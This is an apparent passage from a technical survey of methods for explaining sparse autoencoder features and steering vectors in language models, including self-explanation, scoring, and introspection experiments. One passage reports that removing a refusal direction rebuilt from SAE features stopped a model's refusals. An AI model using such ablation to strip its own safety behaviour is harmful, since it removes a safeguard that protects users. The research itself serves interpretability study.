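When explaining ten features of a new SAE, $C$ dominates, and untrained self-explanation takes far less compute. For a whole dictionary, $C$ is spread over so many features that $r$ and $s$ matter more. For a public SAE, someone has often already done the computation for $C$ and published the examples. In the image experiments, $r$ is about five times $s$ because the model processes five images instead of one.

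Published estimates of $s$ tend to leave out scoring. Selecting the best of six descriptions requires writing and testing dozens of texts per feature. Pepper and colleagues estimate that generation scoring for the 70B model took 59 processor-hours for 1,000 features and five methods. At that rate, choosing descriptions for all 61,521 features in their dataset would take about 700 processor-hours, many times what training the adapter took. Paulo and colleagues' estimate of 200 dollars per million features for example-based labels also leaves out scoring, so a fair comparison would include scoring for both methods or for neither.

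Adapters and supervised explainers trained on labels made from examples can extend that set of labels, but they can't replace the process that produced it. Meng and colleagues note that their filtered labels are expensive to produce and that their explainer may inherit the labels' errors. Adapters trained on topic vectors don't need such labels, but on Gemma's SAE features they did worse than using no adapter.

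### Different errors, and using both methods

The two methods often describe the same feature differently, and neither is always the more literal. For "compile", the label from top-activating examples gave the word and untrained self-explanation gave the meaning. For a feature that is most active on the word "forever", the label was about lasting and eternal states, and the trained explainer of Meng and colleagues answered "forever". Another of their features is most active on "lively", in contexts as different as debates and music. The label was about energetic social activities, and the explainer answered "lively atmosphere", which is closer but still too narrow. Because Meng and colleagues selected these two cases, the cases don't show that the explainer is usually more exact.

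Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared example-based labels with descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from the tokens a feature's direction promotes or suppresses. This isn't self-explanation, but it uses the same vector, so the results give a rough idea of how often explanations from the vector and from examples differ. Among 100 features for which both descriptions had passed tests of input and output, 41% had similar descriptions. For 23%, the description from the vector was a more general version of the label. For another 23%, the two covered complementary aspects, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

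Using both sources improved the results. On Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the example-based labels had an input score of about 57%, and giving GPT-4o mini both the examples and the promoted tokens raised it to 67%. On the output score, the labels got 49.2% and the descriptions from promoted tokens got 56.5%, and combining the sources did better than either. A single description written from all the evidence tended to do better on the input score, while placing the finished descriptions side by side did best on the output score. Having a model summarise the separate descriptions did worse on both scores, so it seems better to keep the separate descriptions than to merge them.

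Agreement between the methods can also serve as a check on labels. For both models in the image experiments, the more closely a label from the top images matched the answer from the blank image, the better the label scored on generated images. A researcher with thousands of labels could use self-explanation to decide which to trust and which to examine by hand. But two descriptions can agree because both are vague, so the check works best on specific ones.

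A description of the direction helps most when a feature has no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had no recorded activations on Neuronpedia and built prompts from the tokens that each direction promotes or suppresses. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and counted any activation, so some of these activations may be accidental. Still, this method can find examples for features that the corpus missed, and one could also use self-explanations to write such prompts.

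For a public SAE with good labels, reading the top examples is still the best start, particularly when the question is which texts activate a feature. Untrained self-explanation makes more sense for a few directions from a new SAE, or for features that are rarely active. If the aim is to steer with a feature, a description generated from its direction is worth having even when the label is good, because the label may miss how the feature affects the output. For a whole dictionary, one can train an adapter on the more reliable labels, then score its answers and the existing labels on the same texts. If a feature's label scores higher on detection and the adapter's answer scores higher on generation, it is better to store both.

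## Token-level, abstract and polysemantic directions

Results averaged over thousands of features don't show the large differences between kinds of feature. In Gemma 2B, untrained self-explanation can describe a feature for repeated words, but it does poorly on one that is active only on words beginning with "Char". Concrete features like this can be hard to explain because the model is asked for a meaning, and a spelling pattern doesn't have one.

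### Words and spellings

For the "compile" feature in *Self-explaining SAE features* (number 11866), the model gives the word's meaning but not the word. That is reasonable when the question asks for a meaning, since dictionary definitions don't repeat the word either. But the answer would lead a reader to expect an equally strong response to "put together a report", which is unlikely because the feature is only weakly active on synonyms. The repeat prompt is better suited to features tied to a specific word.

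The "Char" feature, number 14054, is harder. Its definitions include "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and something beautiful, pleasant or charming. The model seems to complete the fragment into a whole word and define that word. According to the post, the repeat prompt recovers the token to some extent.

Nguyen printed six definitions that the model gave for this feature in response to what appears to be the original question. All six are about an amount or a sum, which would fit "charge", but none contains the string "char". The model kept writing after the closing quotation mark, though, and in three of the six cases the string appears there, for example in a car that costs "Char$ 15,000". Code that stops at the quotation mark discards this evidence, so for a suspected spelling feature it is worth letting the model write another sentence or two.

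Nguyen's hybrid prompt recovered only "compile" and "Char" at every strength, and the printed answers suggest that the model relied heavily on the example texts. The answers for "Char" mention the Catholic Church and a prison ministry, and one for "compile" mentions web beacons, details that must have come from the examples. If Nguyen replaced only the active token, the rest of a word like "charismatic" also stayed in the sentence and revealed how the word began.

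An explanation can name the right word and still be incomplete. A reader of the post described features that are clearly active on a particular word, but only in some of its uses, sometimes with no pattern the reader could find. The repeat prompt would return the word without indicating which uses activate the feature. Running the model on 20 or 30 ordinary sentences that contain the word is a quick way to check whether the feature is active only in some uses.

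Training seems to help with token-level features. Meng and colleagues' trained explainer produced "gu- prefix" for a feature active at the start of "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". For a feature consistently most active on "sometimes", it produced "sometimes", whereas the existing label was "introduces contingencies". Presumably some of the training labels name words and spellings, so the explainer has learned to give such answers. These are selected cases, and the agreement score can't show how common they are, because the judge counts a broader or closely associated concept as a match.

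### Repetition, opposites and refusal

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, the complex features for Gemma 2B all come from layer 12. The authors interpret them as repetition of the same word, a romantic pair of a woman and a man, a pair of names, connected entities or analogies, the Spanish language, and opposites. For Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model, they add an opening bracket in mathematics, "nth", the construction "For … to …", and refusal. They conclude that the method can produce explanations for abstract features.

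This evidence is thin. The authors chose the examples, decided what each feature meant and judged whether the explanation was right, and they give no success rate for abstract features. Nguyen found that many of the complex features did not seem correct, even in the authors' notebook, and had trouble matching models, layers and feature numbers. After changing the prompt, Nguyen estimated precision above 90% for basic word features and thought that 70 to 80% of complex ones mostly worked. These are impressions from a handful of features. They are consistent with abstract features being somewhat harder to explain, but not with abstraction preventing explanation.

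Layer depth could also produce this difference. Abstract features are often thought to sit in later layers, where agreement with existing labels is lower. But layer 12 is two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2B, and the "Char" feature comes from layer 6. He et al. also got high input scores for features from late layers by inserting them early, so coming from a late layer doesn't by itself make a feature unexplainable.

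The wording of the question looks like a better explanation than the abstractness of the concept. "Repetition", "opposite" and "refusal" are ordinary nouns, so the model can define them as if they were the word "X". A relation between two positions in a text has no such noun. For the pair-of-names feature, Nguyen's shortest question, a placeholder and a question mark, produced answers about relationships. The hybrid prompt failed on the same feature, although it had worked well for "compile". Nguyen found this weird, but it makes sense if a blank in a sentence about two people needs a name, since a name fills the blank correctly but doesn't describe the pair. This is only a hint, because it comes from one feature.

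### Which directions a model can put into words

The best evidence on this point comes from a study of larger models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the directions that make a model likely to say a given word, now or later in the text. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged over a thousand texts:

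$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one direction $v_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by combining a few of these directions.

They then tested whether a concept's place in this space matters for reporting it. They split the activation for a concept, such as a sport, into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component carried only 6 to 7% of the variance. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item and name it, and swapped that item for another in either the J-space component or the remainder, at equal magnitude. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space component and in 5% with the remainder. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026),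 a summary of the study, describes representations outside the J-space as "less reportable", which is a fair reading of these results.

If the same split holds for a vector inserted at a placeholder, the part the model can report is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, because a component with 6.5% of the variance has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$ with the whole. One could inject only the J-space component, but it is unclear whether the answer would then describe the feature or just string the component's words together.

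Gurnee and colleagues also applied their method to SAE features. For a decoder direction $d$, they computed a score $s_w = v_w \cdot d$ for every token and measured how strongly the scores concentrate on a few tokens, using the excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar s)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\bar s)^2\big]\big)^2} - 3.$$

The kurtosis $\kappa$ is zero for a bell curve and large when a few scores are extreme. A feature for numeric limits and ranges, which is active on phrases such as "strictly positive", had a $\kappa$ of 20.9 and top tokens such as "limits" and "Limit". A feature for section headers in academic papers and one for the variable in a loop that counts down both had a $\kappa$ of 0.3. After features that mainly push the next token were excluded, at most about 15% of the dictionary at any layer passed the kurtosis baseline. Most features with low values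 handled syntax or bookkeeping.

The model can readily name the limits feature but not the one for section headers, even though the limits feature is more abstract. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if abstraction caused failure. The low-scoring features are all ones the model uses to process text but seldom has reason to mention.

Self-explanation might work for more than the 15%. The method assigns a direction to each token, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name or is spread over many words, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't insert these features into a question about meaning. Pepper and colleagues found that 49% of Llama Scope features got at least one hit without training, although a lenient rule accounts for some of those. $\kappa$ still looks promising as a way to sort features before asking about them that takes little compute. The averaged matrix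 already beat older methods of reading activations when Gurnee and colleagues computed it from ten texts.

Their work also suggests changing the question. When Claude had to continue a story set in the past, it used the past tense, but the word "past" was not among the top tokens that the method read from the activations. The word did appear among them when they asked Claude when the story took place. A model can use a grammatical property without activating the property's name, and a direct question can activate the name. For a structural feature, it may therefore help to ask "What part of speech is X?" or "What usually comes before X?" instead of what X means. This is untested for SAE features.

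### What activates a feature and what it promotes

An explanation can also look wrong because it describes a feature's output when the reader expected its input. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared the two sides using only the weights. They compared each encoder vector with the input embeddings to see which tokens would activate the feature, and passed each decoder direction through the final normalisation and output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. They counted a side as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and a few tokens dominated the scores.

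In Llama 3.1 8B, the pass rates for decoder and encoder vectors changed in opposite directions with depth. Hardly any early-layer features passed on the decoder side, but more than half did at the last layer. On the encoder side, the pass rate began very high and became negligible after the first third of the model. The two Gemma 2 models did not show this pattern. They use the same embedding table for input and output, and the encoder and decoder vectors of their SAEs point in similar directions. Because the cutoffs are relative to a reference layer, the percentages are more useful for comparing layers than for counting meaningful features.

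To check whether features really promote their top tokens, Liu and Deng removed individual features while the model was running. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a semantic feature changed its top token's score more than removing a matched non-semantic feature did.

An early Llama feature can therefore have an obvious label, such as one particular word, even though its decoder direction promotes no recognisable word. Self-explanation receives only that direction, so it should do worse than example-based explanation on such features and do well at the last layers, where a list of promoted tokens is nearly an explanation already. If the lack of recognisable promoted words were the main obstacle, the untrained method should also do better on Gemma 2 than on Llama. Pepper and colleagues found hit rates of 28.5% on Gemma 2 and 30.1% on Llama, so it probably isn't the main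 obstacle, though the SAEs differ in other ways too.

Some features may not correspond to a word in either the input or the output. Liu and Deng note that a feature can change what a position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. The feature that *Self-explaining SAE features* interprets as a reference from "the first" to "the second" could be one of these, but this is a guess. Measuring the attention pattern with and without the feature would reveal more about it than any definition.

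A grammatical feature can have two correct descriptions that don't match. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features with labels written by people. Some of those labelled "plural nouns" have a note that they predict "are" or "were". An answer about plural verbs would be right about what such a feature promotes, but a judge comparing it with the label might mark it wrong.

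When a feature changes the model's behaviour, the model may act it out instead of describing it. A direction that makes text Spanish could produce a definition in Spanish, and a refusal direction could make the model decline to answer. Both are ordinary steering effects, but a reader might mistake them for explanations. One can check for this by asking an unrelated question, such as what the capital of Peru is, with the injected placeholder still in the prompt. If the model refuses to answer that too, its earlier refusal was a steering effect.

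### Two meanings in one direction

Both prompts produced wrong explanations of feature 8912, the "Sara" and "trace" feature, despite its high self-similarity. High self-similarity shows only that the direction is present at the position where the answer begins, and the model may still be unable to interpret it. The feature may not be polysemantic (active for unrelated things). The two words have no obvious meaning in common, but both contain the letters "ra", so it could be another spelling feature.

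Meng and colleagues did an experiment that bears on polysemantic features, although they didn't design it for that purpose. They injected two features into their trained explainer at once, each at half the usual strength:

| First feature | Second feature | Answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| Love and enthusiasm | Coffee | Love of coffee |
| River names | Overflowing | River overflow |
| Exhaustion and fatigue | Deadlines | Deadlines and exhaustion |
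| Morning time | Coffee | Morning coffee |
| Symptoms of conditions | Assessment tools | Assessment and symptom |

They interpret this as evidence that the explainer combines meanings, and the examples support that interpretation. However, the examples are selected, and the meanings in every pair go together naturally. A harder test would use unrelated meanings, such as coffee and closing brackets.

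What follows for a single direction with two meanings is an inference, since nobody has reported the experiment. Suppose a feature is active on texts about coffee and on unrelated texts about love, always at the same activation value. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions of the two concepts, at right angles and of length one, and let $p$ be the share of active tokens that are about coffee. The decoder direction that gives the smallest squared error is the average of what it has to reconstruct:

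$$d = p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_2.$$

With $p = 0.5$, this vector differs only in length from the one Meng and colleagues would inject for the pair. The model cannot distinguish one feature that means "coffee or love" from two features that are present together, so it should answer "love of coffee" in both cases. That answer is wrong for the polysemantic feature, because text about coffee need not mention love, or vice versa.

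The rarer meaning may also vanish. Its cosine with the decoder direction is

$$\cos(d, u_2) = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}},$$

which is 0.71 when the two meanings are equally common but 0.24 when coffee accounts for 80% of the activity. The answer would then probably be about coffee alone.

If a feature activates on either love or coffee, the description "love of coffee" is wrong but sounds plausible. Generation scoring wouldn't catch the mistake, because texts about loving coffee contain both concepts and would activate the feature strongly. Detection scoring is more likely to catch it, because a judge would reject texts about only coffee or only love, so recall would be low. The direct test is to write ten texts with only the first concept and ten with only the second. If both sets activate the feature, the description should be "love or coffee".

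Example-based explanation has an advantage for polysemantic features because a labeller who reads separate texts can see that some are about coffee and others about love, provided that the top examples include both. Another option is to break the direction into word directions, as Gurnee and colleagues do for activations. This gives a list such as "coffee, love" without relating the items. They count the lack of relations as a weakness of their method, but here it would keep the explanation from including a false relation between coffee and love.

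#### Reversing the direction

Meng and colleagues also injected features with the sign flipped. A standard SAE feature never has a negative activation, so the reversed direction has no meaning in the dictionary, and they don't expect it to give the opposite concept. It usually gave a related one. For example, "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years".

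Meng and colleagues also compared features whose ordinary descriptions are similar but whose directions are not. Two features about lessons have a cosine similarity of only 0.09, yet the explainer described both as "lesson plan" when their directions were reversed. They conclude that the explainer follows how meaning changes with the sign. That may be right for "lesson plan", which is specific, but it is less convincing for two features about information, which have a cosine similarity of 0.002 and were described as "to do" and "how to do something" when reversed. The explainer may tend to produce phrases this general for any unfamiliar vector, and the published comparison includes no random directions to rule that out.

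Flipping the vector's sign is still a useful check, since it takes only one more generation. If a direction and its reverse get the same description, the description doesn't depend on the vector's sign, and it may not depend much on the vector at all.

### Features with no visible pattern

Most features in a large dictionary may not fit any of these descriptions. Meng and colleagues audited 200 random features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B and found that 77.5% had no coherent pattern and only 11.5% had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. With the margin of error for a sample of that size, the ranges are about 71% to 83% for the first figure and about 8% to 17% for the second.

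A feature without a visible pattern isn't necessarily polysemantic. It could be defined by what it promotes, direct attention, or follow a pattern that people don't notice in short excerpts. The audit's results also depend on the dictionary and the auditors' standard. In the 2024 hand check of 100 Gemma 2B features, the researchers judged only 5 to 8 hard to interpret, but that SAE was much smaller and they had already removed features with low self-similarity.

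Meng and colleagues use a filter designed to remove polysemantic features from their training and test sets. They instruct the judge model to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to give a low score to a label that lists different meanings, even when each example matches an item on the list. A feature for coffee and love would be left out of the test set even if it had the correct label "coffee; love".

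The 52.3% agreement on ordinary test features therefore applies to a small part of the dictionary. If the filter let through 11.5% of features, the explainer would have shown agreement with a good label for about

$$0.115 \times 0.523 \approx 6\%$$

of all features. This is a rough figure, since the audit and the test used different layers. It also isn't an estimate of how many features the explainer can describe, because the filter removes some easy cases along with the hard ones. In the audit, 22 features had a clear pattern and a bad label, and the explainer might do well on those. Its performance on the features without a pattern is simply unknown.

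Hit rates can be measured even for features that lack a good label. Running a hit-rate test on both a random sample of the dictionary and the filtered sample would show how much the filter inflates the result.

### Labels that many features share

A description can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. In the data that McCann reanalysed, the 722 features have only 235 different labels between them, and 82.1% share a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" covers 101 features. McCann measures how much a label narrows down the feature by

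$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a,$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that have label $a$. The maximum is 9.5 bits and the labels supply 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to about seven features that the average label can't tell apart.

Many of these features are correctly given the same label. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from two models, 18 layers and several parts of the network. If each layer has its own feature for plural nouns, they should all have the same label. More than half of the repeated labels span several layers. Nearly all of the most common labels are about grammatical number, gender and verbs, so the collection isn't typical of a whole dictionary.

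One remedy McCann proposes is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This seems too harsh, since it would divide the score of a correct "plural nouns" label by 101. It would also count labels that differ only in wording, such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs", as different labels.

McCann's other proposal, discrimination scoring, is better. It takes $k$ features $g$ that tend to be active on the same texts as feature $f$. For each one, it draws a text $t^+$ that activates only $f$ and a text $t^-$ that activates only $g$, and has a judge rate how well each fits the description of $f$:

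$$S_{\mathrm{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the judge's rating. If one feature is active on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour on plural nouns elsewhere, the label "plural nouns" scores about 0.5, which is chance, and "plural nouns in algebra" scores much higher. McCann estimates that scoring a label against eight neighbours, with four pairs of texts for each, takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. This is practical for a few dozen important features but not for a whole dictionary.

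An easier check for self-explanation is to compare a description shared by many features in one SAE with what the model produces for a zero vector or a random direction. A match suggests that the description is a default answer. He et al. avoid most of the false alarms by counting similar descriptions only among features of the same SAE whose directions are far apart.

### Warning signs and their false alarms

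Each of the usual signs of a failed explanation sometimes appears with a good explanation and can be missing from a bad one.

| Sign | False alarm | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-similarity | The reference from "the first" to "the second", which both prompts partly explain | "Sara" and "trace" |
| The definition changes with strength | "Char", where the words change but the spelling doesn't | A default answer that stays the same |
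| Generic wording | A feature that really is broad | A specific definition that is wrong |
| The repeat prompt gives a blank or "repeat" | A concept that no single token names | A related token that isn't the right one |
| Many features share the description | The same concept at several layers | Default answers in different words |

The way answers change can be informative. The untrained definitions of the event-handling feature have nothing in common, but the "Char" answers seem to define charity, charm and perhaps charge, which all start with the same four letters. Before discarding a set of inconsistent definitions, it helps to write down the word each one seems to define and compare the spellings.

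If the explanation is generic, the first thing to try is a lower injection strength, or a higher one with a trained adapter. If it stays generic at every strength, testing a few texts from the broad category will show whether the feature really is that broad.

There are no published error rates for any of these signs. *Self-explaining SAE features* reports that a self-similarity threshold catches many mistakes, but not how many good explanations the threshold discards. Anyone working with a new model can measure both errors on a small scale. The test uses 50 features from one layer, chosen because their top texts make their meaning clear and including some for spellings and grammar, plus 50 random directions. The researcher sets the threshold so that nearly all the random directions fail, then counts how many of the 50 features also fail. If most of the features that fail are for spelling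 or grammar, the researcher can try the repeat prompt or a question about grammar on anything below the threshold before recording it as unexplained.

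## Steering vectors, topic vectors and learned words

Unlike an SAE feature, a steering vector usually has a known intended concept, because its maker chose the texts used to create it and kept it for its effect on what the model writes. An explanation is therefore mainly useful for finding out what else the vector contains.

SAE training pushes each feature towards a single meaning, but nothing in the way steering vectors are made does the same. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) treats these vectors as mixtures and splits them into basis vectors. It steers the model with each basis vector, and a judge model infers that vector's meaning by comparing the steered answers with unsteered ones. Asking a model about the whole mixture is riskier because the model might merge separate meanings into one concept, as it can with a blend of two features. For example, if a politeness vector also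 encodes length, the model might describe it as elaborate courtesy.

### Topic vectors

The cleanest steering vectors come from prompts that differ in only one place. Pepper and colleagues made topic vectors this way, using prompts that consisted of "Tell me about" followed by one of 49,637 Wikipedia article subjects. They recorded the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at the last token before the answer would begin. Because the prompts share their wording, subtracting the average over all subjects removes most of what doesn't depend on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 6 to 20 descriptions of each subject, with instructions that each description identify the subject uniquely. The instructions allowed "Heinrich Heine" but not a phrase about a 19th-century German poet.

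Pepper and colleagues scored each answer by using a separate model to turn it into a vector, then comparing it with vectors made the same way from each subject's title and descriptions. Recall@1 is the share of held-out subjects whose correct entry was the closest to the answer, and recall@100 is the share whose correct entry was among the closest hundred. The trained results below come from an adapter with a full matrix.

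| | Recall@1, untrained | Recall@1, trained | Recall@100, untrained | Recall@100, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, default strength | 0.04% | 82.9% | 0.9% | 98.4% |
| Best of six strengths | 1.3% | 93.7% | 17.2% | 99.6% |

The second row uses whichever answer ranked the right subject highest, so the 82.9% is closer to what a user would get. Untrained self-explanation is scored harshly, since a correct but general definition counts as a failure. Even so, it is close to useless for naming a particular subject.

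The 94% figure applies to new subjects whose vectors were made the same way as the training vectors. Adapters trained on SAE features got the right subject at most 8.7% of the time, even at the best of six strengths. Pepper and colleagues didn't test vectors for behaviours such as flattery, which are further from the training data than vectors for new Wikipedia titles.

A topic vector comes from a prompt that contains the subject's name, so the adapter might recover the name without much of the meaning. Pepper and colleagues tried a prompt that described propagating gradients back through a neural network without using the terms "backpropagation" or "automatic differentiation". All five answers were about these subjects, although the prompt did contain the words "propagating" and "back".

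Pepper and colleagues also compared self-explanation with a "Taboo" baseline, in which the model describes a subject in ordinary text without naming it. The same retrieval test scores the description. Across four Qwen 2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, trained self-explanation scored below the baseline, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. They call the baseline a ceiling, though self-explanation could exceed it because it is allowed to use the subject's name.

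Adapters trained on topics can also describe ordinary activations. In one test, the model completed sentences with an unstated middle step, such as the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, which it gives as "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues generated ten descriptions of the activation at each of 20 token positions in 32 layers, or 6,400 per prompt. The missing name appeared in at least one description for 91.0% of 500 prompts, compared with 56.4% without training. This is weak evidence that the original computation went through Plato, because a single mention was enough to count and a model that receives a vector for *The Republic* can add Plato from its own knowledge.

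### What a known source makes testable

When the source of a vector is known, a researcher can mark an explanation right or wrong without an example-based label. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026). They built difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts, each from 48 positive and 48 negative texts. They also trained vectors for 119 persona behaviours on pairs of preferred and rejected statements. A judge model read the texts, usually eight, that each method produced for a vector and chose the concept from ten candidates.

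| What the judge read | 334 concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from a model trained to write text that activates the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| A summary of the ten words most aligned with the vector | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| The closest texts in a corpus of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Ordinary output of the model while steered | 85.6% | 86.8% |
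| Texts from the untrained model | 19.5% | 13.2% |

Guessing gives 10%. Ordinary steered output is the most important baseline, because anyone who has a steering vector can add it to the model and read the output. No method beat this baseline on the persona behaviours, but the two trained methods beat it by 7 to 10 points on the concepts. The comparison doesn't include asking a model directly what the vector means.

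In this test, the correct answer is the concept the vector's maker intended, so a method can get a perfect score while missing every accidental part of the mixture. One could test whether a method finds accidental parts by deliberately including one. For example, one flattery vector could be built from flattering texts twice as long as the neutral ones, and another from flattering and neutral texts of equal length. A good explanation should mention length only for the first vector.

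### Splitting a vector into features

An indirect way to explain a steering vector is to break it into SAE features and explain those. If the source texts are available, the split follows from the SAE's own equation. Each activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of decoder directions plus an error, so the difference of means is

$$v = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,P} - \bar f_i^{\,Q}\big)\, d_i + \big(\bar e_P - \bar e_Q\big).$$

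Here $\bar f_i^{\,P}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,Q}$ are the average activations of feature $i$ on the positive and negative texts, and $\bar e_P$ and $\bar e_Q$ are the average reconstruction errors. The constant cancels. A feature that is more active on the negative texts gets a negative weight, which the SAE's encoder cannot produce when applied directly to $v$. The length of the error term shows how much the features leave out.

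In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (October 2024), Kharlapenko and colleagues approximated steering vectors with sparse autoencoder features, working mainly with Phi-3 Mini. They used gradient pursuit, which looks for a few features whose weighted sum is close to the vector. For the refusal vector, it found two features whose top texts are about refusal, and one seems more active on apologies. Comparing average feature activations on harmful and harmless prompts gave the same two. Removing the direction rebuilt from features stopped refusals at least as reliably as removing the original, and the model kept its general knowledge. The researchers warn that this result may not be robust, since they tested 100 samples with one safety classifier.

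The sycophancy vector, meant to make the model agree with the user, was harder to break down into features. Of its three features, the first was active on answers, including some incorrect ones, the second seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and the third was active after a multiple-choice answer. The vector came from multiple-choice questions, so these features may reflect a quirk of the dataset. Steering with all three together worked less well than steering with the original vector, and in Gemma and Gemma 2 no small set of features reproduced the vector's effect.

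The "repeated phrases" feature also shows the limits of labelling features by the texts that activate them most. On a general knowledge test with four options per question, it was most active on the correct option 56.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This result did not hold on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also asked Phi-3 Mini about the refusal vector directly. One answer, "refusing to deal with a situation", was a good explanation, but another was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." At high steering strengths, the model refused to answer the question. Reading the texts that most activate the two features avoids this problem because it doesn't steer the model.

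A version that takes less compute is to look up the features most closely aligned with the vector. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this for concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. At least one of the 16 closest features usually had a label related to the concept, and an ordinary SAE gave more directly relevant labels than the dictionary they had designed. The labels could be only loosely related, as when their dictionary returned a feature about cowbells for xylophones.

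### Learned words

One can also train a new word instead of inserting a vector in place of a word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add an entry to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and train only its embedding. Each training prompt is an ordinary question followed by "Give me a … answer", where the new word fills the gap. The training answers show the desired behaviour, such as flattery or brevity. For each of seven behaviours, they used 2,100 examples based on 700 questions.

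Researchers then ask the model what the learned word means. This avoids two difficulties of self-explanation. The word's vector is already at the embedding layer, where the model reads words, and training has set its length, so there is no injection strength to choose. After learning a word that makes it give wrong answers, the model described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although none of its training examples described the behaviour.

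To check a description, Hewitt and colleagues use plug-in evaluation. They put the description in the prompt in place of the learned word and measure how far the model's behaviour moves:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{x-b}{t-b}.$$

Here $x$ is the score with the description, $b$ is the score of the model's default answers and $t$ is the score of the training answers. For a word meant to shorten answers to one sentence, the score is the number of sentences. The table also gives the same measure for the learned word itself.

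| Behaviour | Learned word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions do well on everything except "like", but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, using Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word and to nearly the same questions without it. The prompts also asked for the trained kind of answer, so Gemma's replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is how Gemini picked up the frequent use of "like". A good plug-in score for a long description is therefore only partial evidence that Gemma could explain the word.

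The synonyms do come from Gemma, and some are strange. In an early experiment with one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4, though that model had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they produce the behaviour in models but people see no connection to it. The phrasing of the request can't be the whole cause, because in the main experiment "record", another suggested synonym for the one-sentence word, had no effect.

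Many of the synonyms seem to be left over from the word that training started from. The embedding for short text began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms include "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and the model offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". A request for synonyms may therefore return what the vector meant before training. Training the same behaviour from several starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur would remove most of the leftover ones.

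Plug-in evaluation should also work for steering vectors, with the steered model's behaviour as $t$. If the description of a flattery vector produces flattery when used as an instruction, the description matches the vector's main effect. But an instruction can cause the same behaviour through different internal computations, so the test can't show that the model represents the phrase and the vector in the same way.

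### Asking whether the model notices an injection

The question "What does X mean?" assumes that there is something to interpret. In experiments published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The vectors came from "Tell me about" prompts, a method that Pepper and colleagues adopted for their topic vectors. The best Claude models detected and named about 20% of the injected concepts, with almost no false alarms.

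The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model reports an injection, and the false-alarm rate is the share of trials without an injection in which it reports one. The naming rate is the share of injected trials in which the model both reports an injection and names the concept. A detection rate means little unless it is compared with the false-alarm rate. For example, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had no chat training, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

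Several groups have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (*Did I See It or Think It?*, 2026) showed six vision-language models a plain grey image along with the question. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected the vector into an earlier turn of the conversation and removed it before asking.

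| Source | Model | Detection | Naming | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
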